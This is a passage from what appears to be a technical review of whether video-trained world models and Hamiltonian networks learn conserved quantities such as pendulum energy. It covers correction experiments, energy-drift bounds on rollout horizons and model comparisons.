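Here z contains the 12 coordinates, C₀ is the starting value of C and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.4, the strongest setting, each correction removes roughly 40% of the current drift.

Over 50 steps, this lowered the error in the predicted images by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks. In the damped networks, the same procedure changed the error by 0.5%. Bao also tried 20 random polynomials in each frictionless network, and these raised the error by a median of 54%.

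Random polynomials are a lenient comparison, however. Most of them should change as the pendulum moves, so holding them constant obstructs the motion. The result confirms that holding C constant doesn't obstruct it, as we would expect of a conserved quantity, but it is weaker evidence that the value of C matters. A stricter control would push each rollout towards the value of C from a different trajectory. If C encodes the energy, the wrong value should make the predicted swings too wide or too narrow.

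In one network, three of the 20 random constraints also beat the recovered one, C, across the range of strengths. The best cut the error by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for C. Bao doesn't know why. The correction may help partly by keeping the hidden state within its usual range, which would have nothing to do with energy. Pulling the state towards the nearest one encoded from real video would test this.

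The drift in C helps indicate which predictions fail, as its accumulated size explained about 19% of the variance in how much rollouts deteriorated, compared with 2% for a formula based on time alone. But the study covers only one physical system and three trained networks per condition, and Bao fitted C on the same 52 trajectories used to test the correction. Testing the correction on new videos would show how much of the 3% improvement remains.

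Image error also can't show whether the corrected pendulum has the right energy. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found, using TD-MPC2 on a motor-driven pendulum, that an edit inside a world model may not have the physical effect its designer intended. Without edits, the model's ten-step paths were closer to the truth than those of a method that looked up the most similar recorded state, and the difference was statistically significant in six of seven training set-ups.

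Francisco and colleagues then changed part of the hidden state and compared the effect on the prediction with the effect of the same change in the simulator. The average relative errors ranged from 1.29 to 1.61 after ten steps and from 1.73 to 2.27 after 25. A model that didn't respond at all would have a relative error of 1, so the model's responses were worse than no response. Some of this error may come from the linear map used to translate hidden states into observations. They also made the edits with unusually fast pendulums, where a model is likely to be least accurate.

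### A constant inside the network may not be the energy

Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, argues that researchers should check the physical energy directly, by decoding the predicted hidden state into a position and momentum and putting these into the known energy formula. A network can keep an internal quantity constant while the decoded energy drifts. One of Wang's orbit models had Hamiltonian structure built in and kept its internal energy nearly constant, with a drift of 0.034 per step, but this internal energy did not match the physical energy or angular momentum.

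Wang also derives a bound on how long a rollout will stay near its level set. The guaranteed number of steps is

T = (m·ε − e₀ − e_r)/δ, rounded down.

The tolerance ε is the permitted distance from the level set, and m is the smallest slope of the energy in that region, so m·ε is the energy error the tolerance allows. The errors from encoding the first observation (e₀) and from reading out the physical state (e_r) are subtracted from m·ε, and the remainder is divided by δ, the largest change in decoded energy over a single step.

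Take a pendulum released from the horizontal, with E = 1 in the units used earlier. The slope of the energy is √(sin²θ + ω²), which is at least 0.995 everywhere within 0.1 of the level set. A tolerance of 0.1, about 6° at the turning point, therefore allows an energy error of 0.0995. If e₀ = 0.02, e_r = 0.01 and δ = 0.002, then

T = (0.0995 − 0.03)/0.002 = 34.75,

which guarantees 34 steps. The bound is cautious because it assumes that every step pushes the energy in the same direction by the largest possible amount.

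Wang estimates δ from sampled states, so the guarantee could fail if a worse state exists between the samples. The bound also concerns only energy, so a model that predicts no motion at all has δ = 0 and an unlimited horizon. The horizon is therefore useful only alongside an ordinary measure of prediction error.

An internal quantity such as Bao's C can still support a bound if it tracks the decoded energy closely enough. Let g be a function that converts C into an energy, η the largest error of that conversion, L the steepest slope of g and δ_C the largest change in C per step. After n steps, the decoded energy has changed by at most

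2η + L·n·δ_C.

The first term doesn't shrink even if C is perfectly constant. In the pendulum example, a conversion error of 0.05 gives 2η = 0.1, which exceeds the allowance of 0.0995, so the bound guarantees no steps. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a small conversion error. A correlation of 0.97, like those Bao reports, leaves a typical error of about a quarter of the energy's standard deviation after a straight-line conversion. Part of that error comes from the simulator's oscillating energy, and a curved conversion might reduce the error.

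### States, learned coordinates and pixels

Wang compared three kinds of model. The first is an ordinary model with no physical structure. The second is Hamiltonian and uses a symplectic step, which preserves the geometry of Hamilton's equations. The third learns an extra internal quantity and is trained to keep it constant along each trajectory but different between trajectories. It receives no energy labels, but it is explicitly trained to find a conserved quantity, whereas Bao's networks were trained only to predict video.

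The table gives the average or typical number of steps that the bound guarantees.

| Input | System | Tolerance | Ordinary | Hamiltonian | Learned quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Planet's orbit | 1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Learned coordinates | Pendulum | 1 | 22.2 | 23.2 | 28.8 |
| Learned coordinates | Duffing oscillator | 1 | 13.9 | 11.2 | 31.9 |
| Pixels | Pendulum | 2 | 0.4 | – | 1.7 |

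With the true state as input, the Hamiltonian model's typical drift in energy and angular momentum was 0.069 per step, compared with 0.452 for the ordinary model. This advantage disappeared when the network learned its own coordinates. As with LeHami, a symplectic step in learned coordinates may conserve a function other than the physical energy. In contrast, the learned quantity gave longer horizons in seven of eight training runs on both the pendulum and the Duffing oscillator. On an ordinary spring, all the models did about equally well.

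For the pendulum, Wang could predict the decoded energy from the learned quantity with R² = 0.98. But a guarantee based on this quantity was much weaker than one from checking the energy directly, covering an average of 5.1 steps instead of 28.8. It also varied widely between runs, from no steps in two of them to 18 in another.

The pixel results depend on excluding up to 2.3% of the states, where small changes in the hidden state caused large errors in the readout. In a test with three runs, R² fell from 0.92 to 0.49 without the training requirement that the learned quantity stay constant along real trajectories, and to 0.25 without the requirement that it vary. In the second case the quantity collapsed towards a constant, as Ha and Jeong described for networks trained on raw states.

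For orbits in learned coordinates, the bound did not guarantee even one step. Near the star, a small error in position causes a large error in energy, because gravitational energy changes with distance r at a rate proportional to 1/r². Larger hidden states reduced the error only slightly.

The horizons are short even where the method succeeds, and the tolerances are loose. In the pendulum units used earlier, the level set E = 1 comes within 1.41 of the rest point, so a tolerance of 1 covers most of the distance between a wide swing and no motion. The comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the step counts.

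Wang's check would also make Bao's correction test more informative. DreamerV3 produces images, so a researcher could measure the pendulum's angle and velocity in its predicted frames and compute the energy at each step. They could then change C to its value on a different trajectory. Moving a rollout from E = 0.5 to E = 1 should widen its swing from 60° to 90°. If the swing didn't change, C would track the energy without controlling the prediction.
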